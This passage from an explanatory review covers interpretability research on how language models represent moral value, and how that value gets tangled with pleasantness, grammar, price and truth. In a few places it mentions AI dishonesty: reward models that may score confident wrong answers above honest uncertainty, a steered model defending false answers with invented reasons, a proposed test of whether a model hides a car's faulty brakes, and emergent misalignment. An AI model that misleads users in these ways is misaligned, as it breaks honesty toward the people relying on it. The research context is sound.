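Before the correction, the doctor's painful truth scores about the same as the son's kind lie. The correction moves them far apart and puts the doctor's truth above honesty in general. This is an improvement if the grim subject had lowered the doctor's score. But the formula adds 0.75 points for every point of unpleasantness, whether or not the unpleasantness had affected the original score, so it may have overcompensated. The right score for the kind lie is also unclear. People disagree about such lies, and an average rating near zero could come from raters who all consider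 the lie neutral or from two groups with opposite views.

The profitable lie's hedonic score depends on whose feelings the hedonic axis represents. The seller is pleased with the money, but the buyer will be much less pleased on discovering the lie. If the buyer's experience scored −0.70 on the hedonic axis and the cosine stayed at 0.6, the corrected moral score would be (−0.40 + 0.42) / 0.8 ≈ 0.03, which would make the same lie look morally neutral.

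### Placing a trait instead of a word

Fitting a direction to many texts about a concept avoids depending on a single word. *Psychological Constructs in Shared Semantic Space* does this for emotions and personality traits using GloVe word vectors, then measures the cosine between each direction and a valence axis. For personality, it uses 300 questionnaire items that 307,313 people answered. It correlates the answers to each item with people's overall scores on a trait, then finds a direction that predicts those correlations from the wording of the items.

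Conscientiousness, the tendency to be organised and dependable, had a cosine of 0.42 with valence. The method worked less well for Agreeableness, the trait closest to honesty because some of its items concern cheating and flattery. Its direction did not significantly predict the correlations (p = .27). The paper attributes this to items that mix warm behaviour with other people's suffering. An item about feeling sympathy for the homeless describes a virtue in unhappy words, much as a painful truth does. With only 60 items per trait, a few such items can have a large effect.

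The valence axis, which came from Warriner's ratings and correlated with them at .73, is also partly moral. Its negative end includes a cluster of words that express moral condemnation, such as "heinous" and "vile". The clusters at its positive end are about beauty and celebration, with words such as "stunning" and "inspired". Such an axis might place dishonesty low because it is wrong, but not place honesty equally high because honesty is neither beautiful nor festive.

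For the emotions, the paper adds a step much like the correction in the invented example. It removes from each emotion's direction what it shares with the average of all 27 emotions, so that the placement does not depend on how emotional a text is in general. After this step, joy and love fell at the pleasant end and anger and fear at the unpleasant end. The step carries a similar risk, since an average over more pleasant than unpleasant emotions would itself contain some valence.

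### Valuing honesty, recognising it and being honest

A high score for honesty on a moral scale is evidence that a model represents honesty as good, but not that it can tell an honest statement from a lie. Telling them apart requires comparing the statement with what the speaker believes. "The shop closes at six" is honest if the speaker believes it, even if the shop closes at five. A model that represents honesty as good and can recognise lies could still give a user a false answer.

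Reward models show that even valuing a word can be very different from behaving honestly. Developers train these networks on people's choices between pairs of replies, then use the networks' scores to train chatbots. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) had ten reward models score every token in their vocabularies as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" A small reward model based on Google's Gemma gave some of its highest scores to "love", "wonder" and "bliss". Another by the same developer, based on Meta's Llama, preferred "freedom" and also gave "loyalty" a high score. The scores therefore mix pleasant states with ideals and virtues.

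Tokens with a positive tone generally scored higher, and more common words also scored higher in eight of the ten models. Controlling for tone reduced that number to five. "Honesty" might therefore outscore "candour" merely because it is more familiar.

Christian and colleagues also compared the reward models' rankings with those from a website where volunteers choose which of two things they rank higher. The website covers more than 7,000 items, such as gravity and sliced bread. The average rank correlation between a reward model and the volunteers was 0.29 (Kendall's τ), meaning they ordered about 65% of pairs the same way, compared with 50% by guessing. Two reward models agreed on about 78% of pairs. The volunteers ranked "Universe" first, while its average rank among the reward models was 320th. The volunteers were not a representative sample, and the question they answered also mixed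 different kinds of value.

These scores are a poor guide to how a reward model would rate honest answers in practice. The model could give the word "honesty" a high score as the greatest thing ever and still score a confident wrong answer above an honest "I don't know".

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, studied preferences that language models express themselves. They had 23 models choose between pairs drawn from 500 outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or a 10% fall in global poverty. They then fitted a utility to each outcome, with a mean μ and a variance σ², so that the probability of preferring x to y is

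P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

Φ converts a difference into a probability using the normal distribution. If the mean for x is 0.6 higher and both variances are 0.18, the model should choose x about 84% of the time.

Next, they trained linear probes to predict these utilities from the hidden states for each outcome. In larger models, the probes predicted choices nearly as well as the fitted utilities did. The hidden states therefore contain information about the model's own choices, which a match with human ratings would not establish. But the utilities put a kayak and a fall in poverty on the same scale, so the probe may combine moral, hedonic and economic value. If an honest act had a high utility, we could not tell which kind of value made it attractive.

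Mazeika and colleagues also tested whether the utilities predict answers to open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option with the highest utility just over 60% of the time. This is a strong connection if there were many options, but the models still named something else in nearly 40% of their answers. The questions were also about imagined situations, and a model that prefers honesty in such questions may not be equally honest when a lie would help it complete a task.

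*BACH-V* (Zhang, Kang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing both recognition and action. It covers six open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters and ten values, including integrity, the closest to honesty, and satiety and rest, which are closer to pleasure. For each value, GPT-4o wrote 800 abstract texts, half of them relevant to the value, and scored every token for relevance from 0 to 6. The researchers trained linear probes to predict these scores from the models' internal activations, then applied the probes to stories about concrete events and to the reasoning behind decisions.

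Each probe generally scored texts about its own value higher than texts about the other nine. A story need not name the value, so the models seem to connect abstract values with concrete cases. But the probes measure how relevant a text is to a value, not how good the conduct in it is. Stories about an accountant who embezzles and one who reports the theft are both relevant to integrity. The result therefore does not show that the models rank honest acts above dishonest ones, or that they can detect whether a particular statement is a lie. GPT-4o wrote some of the concrete stories, and its style may have made them easier for the probes to identify.

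Adding a probe's direction to the activations changed which events the models classified as relevant to the value and which of two actions they chose in a story. It did not change their judgements of the abstract descriptions. Zhang and colleagues take this to mean that abstract values act as stable anchors. The abstract texts may instead make their subject so obvious that the models' answers were already nearly certain, leaving little room for steering to change them. The researchers had excluded such nearly certain cases from the concrete events.

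Choosing an action for a character is also different from being honest with a user. A more direct test would give a model a reason to lie, for example by telling it that a car has faulty brakes and instructing it to sell the car. Researchers could check whether steering along the moral axis makes the model disclose the fault more often than equally strong steering in a random direction does.

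## Moral, grammatical and economic value confused

The correction for honesty in the previous section assumed that two value scales can overlap in a model more than they should. To measure this excess overlap, Cho, Li and Leshinskaya wrote 136 sentences for *Value Entanglement* in which one kind of value is unrelated to the other. The study follows up the misplaced lottery win that Leshinskaya and Chakroff reported in 2023, but compares moral value with correct grammar and price rather than with pleasantness. Its first version, from 2025, covered only morality and grammar.

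Any effect of morality on ratings of grammar or price is an error, because how well someone behaved does not change whether a sentence contains a mistake or how much a watch costs. Some overlap between morality and pleasantness, however, may be legitimate, as with comforting a frightened child.

### Seventeen acts in eight versions

The sentences describe 17 acts in the first person. Seven are good (such as adopting three siblings to keep them together), seven are bad (such as stealing medication from an elderly patient) and three are neutral (such as watching TV instead of going to an optional work event). Each act appears in four versions (with no errors, one, two or three, and four or more), for 68 sentences in total. The least grammatical version of the sentence about donating a kidney is "I donating me kidney four save stranger lifes". People rated it −7.00 for grammar but 8.66 for morality,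 nearly the same moral rating as the correct version. Across all 68 sentences, people's grammar and morality ratings were almost unrelated (r = .05).

Another 68 sentences each add a background object to an act, at one of four price levels. While donating the kidney, for example, the narrator notices a watch on the nurse's wrist, which ranges from a $25 Casio to a $39,500 Patek Philippe. People did not rate these sentences, so the researchers compared the models' price ratings with the logarithm of the retail price, which treats a rise from $25 to $250 like a rise from $2,500 to $25,000. The retail price is a fair standard of accuracy, but it doesn't show whether people would also underrate a clock that hangs next to someone selling fake cancer drugs.

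Each model rated sentences on a scale from −10 to 10, in random batches of ten and for one kind of value at a time. It did this 100 times.

### Ratings of grammar and price

All 34 models that write replies judged morality much as people do. Their moral ratings correlated with human moral ratings at .91 to .99, and hardly at all with human grammar ratings (.04 to .09) or with price. Their ratings of grammar and price were much more uneven, as these correlations for seven of the models show:

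| Model | Grammar ratings with human grammar ratings | Grammar ratings with human moral ratings | Price ratings with retail price | Price ratings with the model's moral ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | .70 | .56 | .31 | .46 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | .72 | .45 | .30 | .73 |
| Gemma 3 4B | .80 | .41 | .03 | .89 |
| Gemma 3 27B | .80 | .40 | .81 | .14 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | .96 | .09 | .61 | .46 |
| GPT-5.4 | .96 | .07 | .95 | .03 |
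| Claude Opus 4.6 | .98 | .06 | .94 | .00 |

Qwen2.5 7B, a small open model, rated the grammar of "I abandoned my children at a rest stop because they were being difficult" at −3.77, though the sentence has no mistakes and people rated it 8.22. People rated a sentence about using "my retirement saving" (which should be "savings") to fund clean water projects at 4.95, but the model rated it 9.29. Across all 68 sentences, morality accounts for about a fifth of the variance in this model's grammar ratings (.45² ≈ .20).

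The paper describes the grammar effect as largely confined to open models, whose weights anyone can download, and finds it in 11 of them. But GPT-3.5, a closed model, has the highest correlation in the full table. The effect is not reliably weaker in newer models. It was weaker in the Qwen3 models than in Qwen2.5, but stronger in Mistral Small 3.2 (a correlation of .34) than in an earlier Mistral Small (.13).

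Price ratings rose significantly with morality in 19 models, including the closed models GPT-5.4 nano and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. In Gemma 3 4B, an extreme case, morality accounts for 79% of the variance in price ratings, while the price itself accounts for almost none.

Across all the models, size did not predict either effect. Cho and colleagues take this as evidence that the confusion does not come from representing too many concepts in too few dimensions. Within several families, however, the price effect is weaker in larger models. It falls from .89 to .34 to .14 across the 4B, 12B and 27B versions of Gemma 3, and from .46 in GPT-5.4 nano to about zero in the two larger versions. The Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 families do not follow this pattern. In the families that do, a small model may not have learned what an Arch KRGT-1 motorcycle costs, so it can use only the rest of the sentence.

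The wording of the prompt also affected the correlations. When the prompt defined economic value as the market price of the object, regardless of any moral connotations, only five of the 19 price correlations remained significant. Some models had probably interpreted "economic value" more broadly than the researchers intended. When the prompt defined grammaticality, six of the 11 grammar correlations remained significant.

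Adding rated examples to the prompt had the opposite effect on grammar, strengthening the correlation between grammar and moral ratings in 10 of the 11 models, for instance from .48 to .72 in Qwen2.5 7B. The choice of examples may partly explain this. The correct sentences were about children playing happily and a girl finishing her homework, while one of the incorrect ones was about someone who never goes to school on Mondays.

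When the models reasoned step by step before rating, the grammar effect was no longer significant in any of the 11, but the price effect remained in four of the 19. Most of these models can separate the kinds of value if they write out their reasoning first. Qwen2.5 7B was an exception, as price still correlated with morality at .68.

### Why the effect runs one way

Bad grammar barely lowers the models' moral ratings, and an expensive watch does not raise them. This could mean that morality has a special influence on other judgments. Overlap between two directions does not explain a one-way effect by itself, because their cosine is symmetric. But the effect can look one-sided even when two kinds of value mix equally, if one varies more than the other.

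Suppose a model's internal estimate of morality, M, varies three times as widely across the sentences as its estimate of grammar, G. The two are independent, and each rating includes a fifth of the other estimate:

moral rating = M + 0.2G

grammar rating = G + 0.2M

If M has a standard deviation of 3 and G has a standard deviation of 1, the grammar rating correlates with morality at 0.6 / √(1 + 0.36) ≈ .51, while the moral rating correlates with grammar at only 0.2 / √(9 + 0.04) ≈ .07. These are close to the correlations of .45 and .06 for Qwen2.5 7B, even though the example mixes the two values equally in both directions.

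Morality varies widely in the test sentences, which include a kidney donation and an attack meant to maximise casualties. Sentences with small moral differences and much worse grammar would test this explanation well. If morality still influenced grammar ratings more than grammar influenced moral ratings, a special influence of morality would be more plausible. It could come, for example, from training that rewards a model for treating harmful content as bad whatever the question is.

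### Directions inside the models

Cho and colleagues also looked for the overlap in the hidden states of nine open models. They built the moral direction from 48 good and 48 bad acts, as described in the previous section, and none of these acts is among the 17 test acts. They built the grammar and price directions the same way, using the hidden state at the last token for all three. The grammar direction came from pairs such as "I go to the store everyday" and "I goes to the store everyday", and the price direction came from expensive and cheap objects, such as a superyacht and an inflatable pool float.

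In layer 21 of Qwen2.5 7B, the projections of the test sentences onto the moral and grammar directions correlated at .75, and morality affected the grammar projection more than the number of errors did. The correlation peaked in that layer, so .75 overstates the overlap in a typical layer. The influence between morality and grammar was also less one-sided than in the ratings, since errors had a small but significant effect on the moral projection in three of the nine models.

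The price results are harder to interpret because the correlation changes sign between layers. In Qwen2.5 7B, the moral and price projections correlated at .43 in layer 9 but at −.80 in layer 17. Gemma 2 9B and Mistral Small 24B also had negative correlations in their middle layers (−.47 and −.56). Good deeds therefore project towards the cheap end in those layers, although the same models rate objects near good deeds as more expensive.

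The choice of token may be part of the problem. The price direction comes from the last token of object names. In the kidney sentences, the last token belongs to "life", more than ten words after the watch, and its hidden state may contain little information about the watch. At the layers for which the paper gives detailed results, the price level had no significant effect on the price projection in six of the nine models. The direction works for object names on their own, where its projections correlated with retail prices at .77 in Qwen2.5 7B, but what it measures in the test sentences is much less clear.

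The researchers also compared instruction-tuned models, which have extra training to follow requests, with base models, which have only learned to predict text. Base models are bad at rating sentences, so this comparison used only projections. In the base versions of Qwen2.5 7B, Gemma 2 9B and Mistral Small 24B, moral projections already correlated significantly with those for grammar and price. The overlap therefore begins before instruction tuning.

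Instruction tuning made no significant difference in the middle layers of Qwen2.5 7B. In Mistral Small 24B, the correlations in the base and tuned versions differed by 1.07 for grammar and 1.31 for price, at one layer each. Differences greater than 1 mean that the base and tuned correlations had opposite signs at those layers, so tuning does not simply add to an existing overlap.

### Embedding models

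The grammar axis almost completely failed to track human grammar ratings in embedding models. The researchers built it from phrases such as "syntactically well-formed" and "poorly written", and the moral axis from phrases such as "morally virtuous" and "ethically depraved". In OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large, the grammar axis correlated with human grammar ratings at .14 and with human moral ratings at .68. The moral and grammar axes correlated with each other at .58, but each correlated at only .04 with a control attribute, physical movement.

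In Google's embedding model, moral and grammatical value were confused in both directions. Positions on the moral axis correlated with human ratings of both morality (.53) and grammar (.33). Positions on the price axis had no consistent relationship with morality, correlating at .62 in Google's model and −.19 in OpenAI's.

These models may be poorly suited to studying grammar, because they are trained to group texts by meaning, and a few wrong verb endings hardly change what a sentence means. A sentence about a kidney donation is also not about grammar, so its similarity to the word "ungrammatical" may depend mostly on the word's negative tone. The result is therefore a stronger reason to avoid building axes from evaluative phrases than to draw conclusions about how chat models represent grammar.

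### Flipping the moral direction

To test whether the moral direction affects the other ratings, the researchers changed the hidden states at one layer while a model rated the sentences. For a hidden state x and a moral direction d of length 1, the new hidden state is

x′ = x − α(d · x)d

Ordinary ablation (α = 1) did not give reliable results in the researchers' validation tests, so they used α = 2, which they call double ablation. This changes a projection of 3 to −3, so it reverses the moral information along the direction instead of removing it.

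Double ablation raised the correlation between Qwen2.5 7B's price ratings and retail prices from .20 to .55 at the best layer. Its grammar ratings also became more accurate, but its moral ratings became less accurate. The results were similar in Gemma 2 9B and Mistral Small 24B. The improvement suggests that Qwen2.5 7B contains price information that moral value normally obscures, so a lack of information about brands cannot fully explain its errors.

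Reversing the moral information may improve the price ratings by introducing a new error that cancels the old one. If all of morality's influence on the ratings passed through this direction, reversing it would make objects near good deeds seem too cheap instead of too expensive. But suppose the total influence is 0.4, with 0.2 passing through the direction at that layer and 0.2 through the rest of the model. Ordinary ablation leaves an influence of 0.2, while double ablation leaves 0.2 − 0.2 = 0. The paper calls the result a repair, which is a fair description of the ratings, but the model's representations may be just as entangled as before.

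The researchers counted a change as significant only if it also differed from the change in the model's ratings of animal size, so a general disturbance of the model is unlikely to explain those changes. A comparison with a random direction would also have tested whether the improvement depends on the moral direction.

### Valence, rarity and brand names

Good deeds are usually more pleasant to read about than bad ones, so the models could be responding to valence rather than moral value. The original sentences can't be used to tell the two apart, because their moral and valence ratings correlated at 1.00. These ratings came from Claude Opus 4.8, which the researchers used in place of human raters for some controls.

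Cho and colleagues therefore wrote 17 morally neutral scenes, from a hot bath on a cold day to a rotting rat behind a cupboard, and varied their grammar and background objects as before. In the 11 models where morality affected grammar ratings, the correlation between valence and grammar ratings averaged less than .2, compared with .37 for morality, and was significant in only one model. This is good evidence that valence is not the main cause of the grammar effect. Valence may still contribute, since all 11 correlations were positive and a rotting rat is much less unpleasant than a mass-casualty attack.

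Valence correlated significantly with price ratings in eight of the 19 models. In three of these, the correlation was higher than the one between morality and price: Qwen2.5 7B (.85 against .73), Qwen3 8B (.82 against .67) and GPT-5.4 nano (.49 against .46). In these three models, the apparent influence of morality on price may mostly be an influence of valence.

A second control varied morality and valence more independently within the same sentences. In one pair, a market trader has a terrible morning but runs after a customer who has overpaid by twenty, while another sells out by noon and keeps the extra money. Claude rated both scenes 5.0 for valence, but rated the first 7.0 for morality and the second 2.8. Across the new sentences, morality and valence correlated at .57 in the grammar set and .67 in the price set.

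On these sentences, Qwen2.5 7B's grammar ratings still correlated with its moral ratings at .38, or .30 after controlling for valence. Its price ratings correlated with its moral ratings at .45, and controlling for valence left that almost unchanged at .46. The price result is surprising because valence strongly affected this model's price ratings in the neutral scenes.

Claude's valence ratings are a weak point in this control. Its ratings of morality, grammar and price correlated at .94 or more with human ratings or retail prices, but the paper reports no such check for valence. The correlation of 1.00 between morality and valence in the original sentences is suspicious, because forgiving the drunk driver who killed one's brother is admirable but not very pleasant. If Claude's valence ratings partly measure morality, controlling for them also removes some of the moral effect, and the true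 effect on grammar could be larger than .30. If the ratings are just inaccurate, the .30 could still include some influence of valence.

Rarity is a less likely explanation. Immoral acts and ungrammatical sentences might both be unusual in text, and a model might give low ratings to anything unusual. The researchers tested this with perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is according to a model. In Qwen2.5 7B, perplexity correlated at −.59 with grammar ratings but only at −.15 with moral ratings. After controlling for perplexity, grammar and moral ratings still correlated at .49.

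The researchers also checked whether the price direction depends on brand names, which may differ from ordinary words in how often they appear in text. They replaced items such as "Banksy painting" with generic ones such as "famous painting" and rebuilt the direction. The peak correlation between moral and price projections, averaged across three models, rose from .30 to .71, so brand names in the examples did not cause the overlap. However, the test sentences still name brands, so this control does not address models that have not learned what the brands cost.

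All the main results depend on the same 17 acts. The four versions of an act have nearly the same moral value, so significance tests that treat the 68 sentences as independent overstate the certainty. The market traders and the other new scenes reduce this concern, but only for Qwen2.5 7B.

Cho and colleagues conjecture that entanglement may be related to emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow kind of harmful behaviour, such as writing insecure code, makes it behave harmfully in other ways.

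The study did not test whether models confuse moral with hedonic value. Its neutral scenes would suit such a test, but the researchers asked models to rate them only for valence, grammar and price, not for morality.

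## Whether the moral scale is a general scale of approval

In many of the models that Cho and colleagues tested, ratings of grammar or price rose with the morality of an unrelated act. This would make more sense if those models used one scale of approval for acts, sentences and watches, with no separate moral scale. One study found a direction that separates statements a model supports from statements it opposes, and also true statements from false ones. Another located parts of models that help produce moral verdicts and tested whether they also help produce verdicts on manners, prudence and luck.

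### One axis for good and true

In *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models*, Lu, Song and Wang (2025) gave Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a mid-sized chat model from 2024, 175 opinion statements such as "Abortion should be a legal option". The model had to answer A to support the statement or B to oppose it. In a second version, it answered with a number from 0 (complete opposition) to 9 (complete support). The researchers then ran PCA on the hidden states at the last token of the prompt, using 134 statements that the model supported and opposed about equally often.

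They chose layer 28 of 48, where the first components from the two answer formats were most alike (correlation .761). In that layer, the first component accounted for 26.3% of the variance, and a statement's position along it correlated at .892 with the model's answer. No other component had a correlation above .3. The balanced statements helped PCA find this axis, much as the friendly and hostile verbs did in the BERT study.

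Lu and colleagues built two more axes in the same way, one by having the model classify single words, such as "gain" and "loss", as positive or negative, and the other by having it classify statements about the alphabet, such as "'a' comes before 'b'", as right or wrong. They projected the hidden states for the words onto both the opinion axis and the word axis, and the two sets of positions correlated at .964. The corresponding correlations were .995 for the alphabet statements and .988 for simple sums such as "1 + 2 = 4". They named the opinion axis the valence-assent axis because it seems to combine what is good with what the model accepts as true.

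Steering gave similar results. When the researchers pushed the hidden states towards support, the model also rated news headlines as more positive and leaned towards "correct" over "incorrect". Its choice between words such as "apple" and "banana" did not change significantly, so the effect was not just a general disturbance of the model. A push against the truth made the model more likely to answer factual questions wrongly, and it often gave reasons that supported the wrong answer. For example, it defended the claim that "ice" comes before "house" in the alphabet by writing that "i" comes before "h". The regression slopes in the paper appear to be standardised, so they show that the answers shifted consistently but not by how many percentage points.

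"Valence" is broader here than in the studies that derived a valence axis from emotions. The 80 pairs of valued words include happy–sad, but also moral–immoral, profitable–unprofitable and true–false. The .964 therefore links the opinion axis to nearly every kind of goodness. The list has separate groups of moral and emotional words, but the paper does not report projecting each group separately, which would have shown whether the axis follows one more closely than the other.

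### Similar positions on different axes

A correlation of .995 suggests that the opinion axis and the truth axis are practically the same direction, but they are not. The supplement to the paper compares the directions themselves, and their similarity is .640. For the opinion axis and the word axis it is .556. (The measure is a correlation between the entries of the two vectors, which is usually close to their cosine similarity.)

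Positions can agree much better than directions if the items vary mostly along one line. Suppose the hidden states for the words have a standard deviation of 3 along the word axis v, but only 0.5 along a direction w at right angles to it. Let the opinion axis be 0.6v + 0.8w, which has a cosine of 0.6 with v. A word that lies 3z along v and 0.5e along w, where z and e are independent and have a standard deviation of 1, projects onto the opinion axis at

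0.6 × 3z + 0.8 × 0.5e = 1.8z + 0.4e

Its position on v is 3z, so the correlation between the two positions is 1.8 / √(1.8² + 0.4²) ≈ .98. A cosine of 0.6 is therefore enough to produce correlations like those in the paper. This is still a large overlap, but it leaves room for much that is specific to opinions, words or facts.

Lu and colleagues repeated the analysis in seven other models:

| Model | Valence, positions | Valence, directions | Truth, positions | Truth, directions |
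|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | .991 | .617 | .999 | .804 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | .992 | .684 | .989 | .660 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | .964 | .556 | .995 | .640 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | .861 | .473 | .994 | .526 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | .950 | .595 | .988 | .606 |
| Mistral 7B | .873 | .327 | .947 | .521 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | .985 | .555 | .741 | .382 |
| Gemma 2 9B | .993 | .677 | .950 | .511 |

Steering along the axis shifted both opinions and headline ratings in all eight models. Five of the models belong to one family, so the eight results are not fully independent, but the other three show the same pattern with somewhat more variation.

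### Approval or a coming "yes"

In all of these tasks, the favourable judgement went with an affirmative answer, such as "support", "positive", "right" or a high number, so the axis might only reflect the answer the model is about to give. The alphabet task offers some evidence for this. In seven of the eight models, position on the axis predicted the model's own answer better than it predicted the truth. The clearest case is Gemma 2 9B, which was right only 51% of the time. The axis predicted its answers perfectly (an AUC of 1.00) but the truth much less well (.71). In Qwen2.5 72B, however, the axis predicted the truth almost perfectly (.999) and the model's answers less well (.938), which would be odd if the axis only reflected the upcoming answer.

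The main task used M and N instead of A and B, so the axis is not tied to the letters A and B, but the problem remains because M always meant positive. Steering also changed the position the model argued for in free text, so the axis is unlikely to merely select the next token. It could still be a tendency to affirm whatever the prompt puts forward.

Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, shows that approval and affirmation can come apart in a model's answers. The study put 20 moral dilemmas to ten recent models and asked both whether they approved of an action and whether they opposed it. Suppose a model says yes to "approve" 80% of the time and yes to "oppose" 60% of the time, so that it says no to "oppose" 40% of the time. Its answers favour the action with probability 0.8 in one wording and 0.4 in the other. Huang separates these into

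stance = 0.8 + 0.4 − 1 = 0.2

pull of the answer = 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4

This model leans slightly towards the action, but the way the question is asked affects its answers more than its view does. Huang also varied the printed order and the labels, which made it possible to find the source of the pull. Claude Sonnet 4.5, without extended reasoning, had a pull of −0.91 on a scale from −1 to 1, mostly towards the word "no" and partly towards the option printed last. GPT-5.6-Luna, at its lowest reasoning setting, had almost no pull towards either word, but a pull of 0.42 towards the affirmative verdict, whatever symbol stood for it. Lu and colleagues always listed support first and labelled it A, so their opinion task can't separate approval from a pull towards a label, a printed position or the affirmative verdict.

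Huang studied only answers. In *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace*, Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026) made a similar separation in the hidden states, though not for Lu's axis. They built a direction from the hidden states of models that were judging whether an answer was correct, whether one sentence followed from another, or whether a reply was safe. They then negated the question, for example by asking whether the answer was incorrect. The direction would work as well as before if it held only the judgement, but would put most items on the wrong side, with an AUC well below .5, if it held only the yes or no the model was about to give. The AUC fell to about chance, at .504 for sentences that follow from one another and .480 for safety.

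This result would occur if a position were the sum of the judgement and the answer the model is about to give, because the two add up under the ordinary question and cancel when "no" becomes the favourable answer. The figures are averages, so they could also combine models that reversed their answers with models that ignored the negation. To remove the part that depends on the answer, Jang and colleagues compared hidden states for the same item under different instructions, found the few directions in which they differed, and removed those from the judgement direction. The AUC then rose to .827 and .891.

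The effect of negation also depends on depth. For judgements of correctness, negating the question made almost no difference halfway through the models (an AUC of .783 against .786), but a large difference nine tenths of the way through (.632 against .813). Lu's axis comes from a layer about 60% of the way through Qwen2.5 14B, one of the models that Jang and colleagues also used, so it may mostly represent judgement. But PCA finds the direction of greatest variation, which may differ from a direction built from labelled examples. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) reports that the direction for true statements shifted when the prompt asked for a judgement and ended with "Answer", but hardly at all without that ending. Lu and colleagues took their hidden states at the point where an answer was due, which is another reason for caution.

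The axis most likely contains both approval and a readiness to affirm. Asking the model, in half of the prompts, which statements it rejects would show how much the axis contains of each. Whether it contains one or both, the axis is not specifically moral. However, the study did not test whether a direction built from good and bad acts would match the axis.

### Theft, bad manners and bad luck

The phrase "Stealing medicine for a dying child is morally" concerns morality, asks for a judgement of someone's conduct and contains the word "morally". A part of a model that affects how the phrase continues might respond to any of the three. Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026), in *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, wrote pairs of phrases to tell these possibilities apart. The two versions of a pair differ in at most three tokens:

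| What differs | Better version | Worse version |
|---|---|---|
| Morality | Comforting a crying child at the playground | Mocking … |
| Prudence | Inspecting the tent before the first camping trip | Forgetting … |
| Etiquette | Greeting the host when you arrive at a party | Avoiding … |
| Taste | Trimming the hedges in front of a historic mansion | Hacking … |
| Evidence | Verifying a surprising statistic before citing it | Trusting … |
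| Quality of a thing | The harvest after a season of steady rain | … severe drought |

Five annotators, who did not know what each pair was for, chose the better version and rated from 0 to 3 how much each standard accounted for the difference. The researchers kept a pair only if at least four of the five chose the intended version and identified the intended class of standard. This left 227 pairs, of which 80 are moral, 107 concern the other four norms and 40 describe things. The moral pairs received an average moral rating of 2.8, compared with 0.2 for the pairs about other norms, so the two categories are clearly separated.

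The study tested the base and instruction-tuned versions of seven Llama, Gemma and Qwen models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. Each prompt gave two example sentences, about a sunny day and a flat tyre, and then a phrase ending in either "is morally" or just "is". The score was the total probability the model gave to 14 approving next words, such as "right" and "good", minus the total for 14 disapproving ones. A model's preference on a pair of phrases was the score of the better version minus that of the worse one.

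### Attention heads and their shares

The attention mechanism in each layer consists of several parallel units called heads. Each head collects information from earlier tokens in its own way and adds the result to the hidden state. A small model such as Llama 3.2 1B has 512 heads. To measure what one head contributes, Liga and colleagues ran the model on the worse version of a pair but replaced that head's output with its output from the better version. If the score for mocking the child rises when a head's output is taken from the version about comforting the child, that head carries some of the difference.

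Raw effects are misleading, because almost all heads can have larger effects on one set of pairs than on another, whatever any single head responds to. The researchers therefore divided each head's effect by the total for all heads on the same pair:

share of head h = |effect of h| / sum of |effects| of all heads

Suppose ten heads have a combined effect of 0.06 out of 0.20 on a pair about theft, and 0.03 out of 0.10 on a pair about manners. Their raw effect is twice as large for theft, but their share is 30% for both, so the ratio of the shares is 1. A ratio well above 1 would suggest that the heads specialise in morality.

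For each model, the researchers had picked ten heads whose effects on an earlier set of moral pairs were especially large compared with their effects on descriptive control pairs, which had different endings and answer words. In a pilot in Llama 3.2 1B, the raw effect on moral pairs, averaged over all heads, was 2.25 times the effect on these controls, but only 1.03 times the effect on pairs about other norms that also ended in "is morally". Without controls that shared this ending, nearly every head would have appeared specific to moral content.

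On the new pairs, the ten heads' share for morality divided by their share for other norms was 1.00 with the word "morally" (97.5% interval 0.92 to 1.07) and 0.90 without it (0.84 to 0.96). The result is more convincing because the researchers had chosen the heads on moral pairs, which should, if anything, have pushed the ratio above 1. With "is morally" but no example sentences, the ratio was 1.12, a small moral preference. Replacing "morally" with "socially" lowered it only to 1.08, so most of the preference does not depend on a moral cue.

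The models' preferences also depend partly on these heads. Replacing the heads' output with its average removed a median of 23% of the preference on moral pairs and 28% on pairs about other norms when the prompt contained "morally". Doing the same to ten random heads removed about 1%. On 400 scenarios from ETHICS that people had labelled acceptable or unacceptable, replacing the original heads' output removed 37 to 39% of the difference in score between the two groups. These scenarios were not written for the study, so the study's own phrasing cannot explain the heads' importance.

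The score itself makes a general result more likely, though, because its approving words include "great" and "sensible" as well as "moral". In another test, the models chose between the two versions as option A and option B, with no evaluative word in the prompt or the answer. Removing the ten heads still reduced the moral preference by a median of 24%, but the reduction was larger than for every one of 20 random sets of heads in only six of the 14 models. In the other models, the heads may matter mainly for putting a judgement into words.

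### Where luck comes in

The ten heads' share was about a fifth larger for the four other norms than for descriptions of things. This could mean that the heads are specialised for evaluating conduct, but it could also be because the descriptions didn't involve a person. Liga and colleagues therefore added 58 pairs in which something good or bad merely happens to someone, such as winning or losing a raffle, or getting through the winter with or without a cold.

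When the prompt left out the word "morally", the heads had the same share for these pairs as for the four norms (a ratio of 1.00). When the prompt included it, their share was 11% larger for the norms. So in the plain prompt these heads respond to good luck much as they do to good manners, and the difference of a fifth is between phrases about people and phrases about things.

This is the closest the study comes to hedonic value, and it is directly relevant to the lottery win that Leshinskaya and Chakroff found too high on their moral scale. If the same heads carry the information that a raffle win is good and that comforting a child is good, a scale that depends on their output could easily place the two together.

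However, the evidence for hedonic value is indirect. Language models, not the annotators, checked these 58 pairs, and nobody rated them for pleasantness. The example sentences, which describe a pleasant sunny day at the beach and an unpleasant flat tyre, may also have led the model to judge goodness in the widest sense. The heads were about as important for moral and other norms when the researchers left out the examples, but the researchers did not test the raffle pairs without them.

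A share also measures how much a head contributes but not what it contributes, so the same heads could carry moral and other verdicts as different vectors. Liga and colleagues tested this by computing one direction from moral pairs and another from the other norms, each as the average difference between better and worse versions. The two directions had a cosine of 0.72 to 0.94. Adding the direction from the other norms to the hidden states made all 14 models more approving of both moral acts and harvests. This resembles the axis that Lu and colleagues found, but here no yes-or-no question was used.

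### Features that respond to the word "morally"

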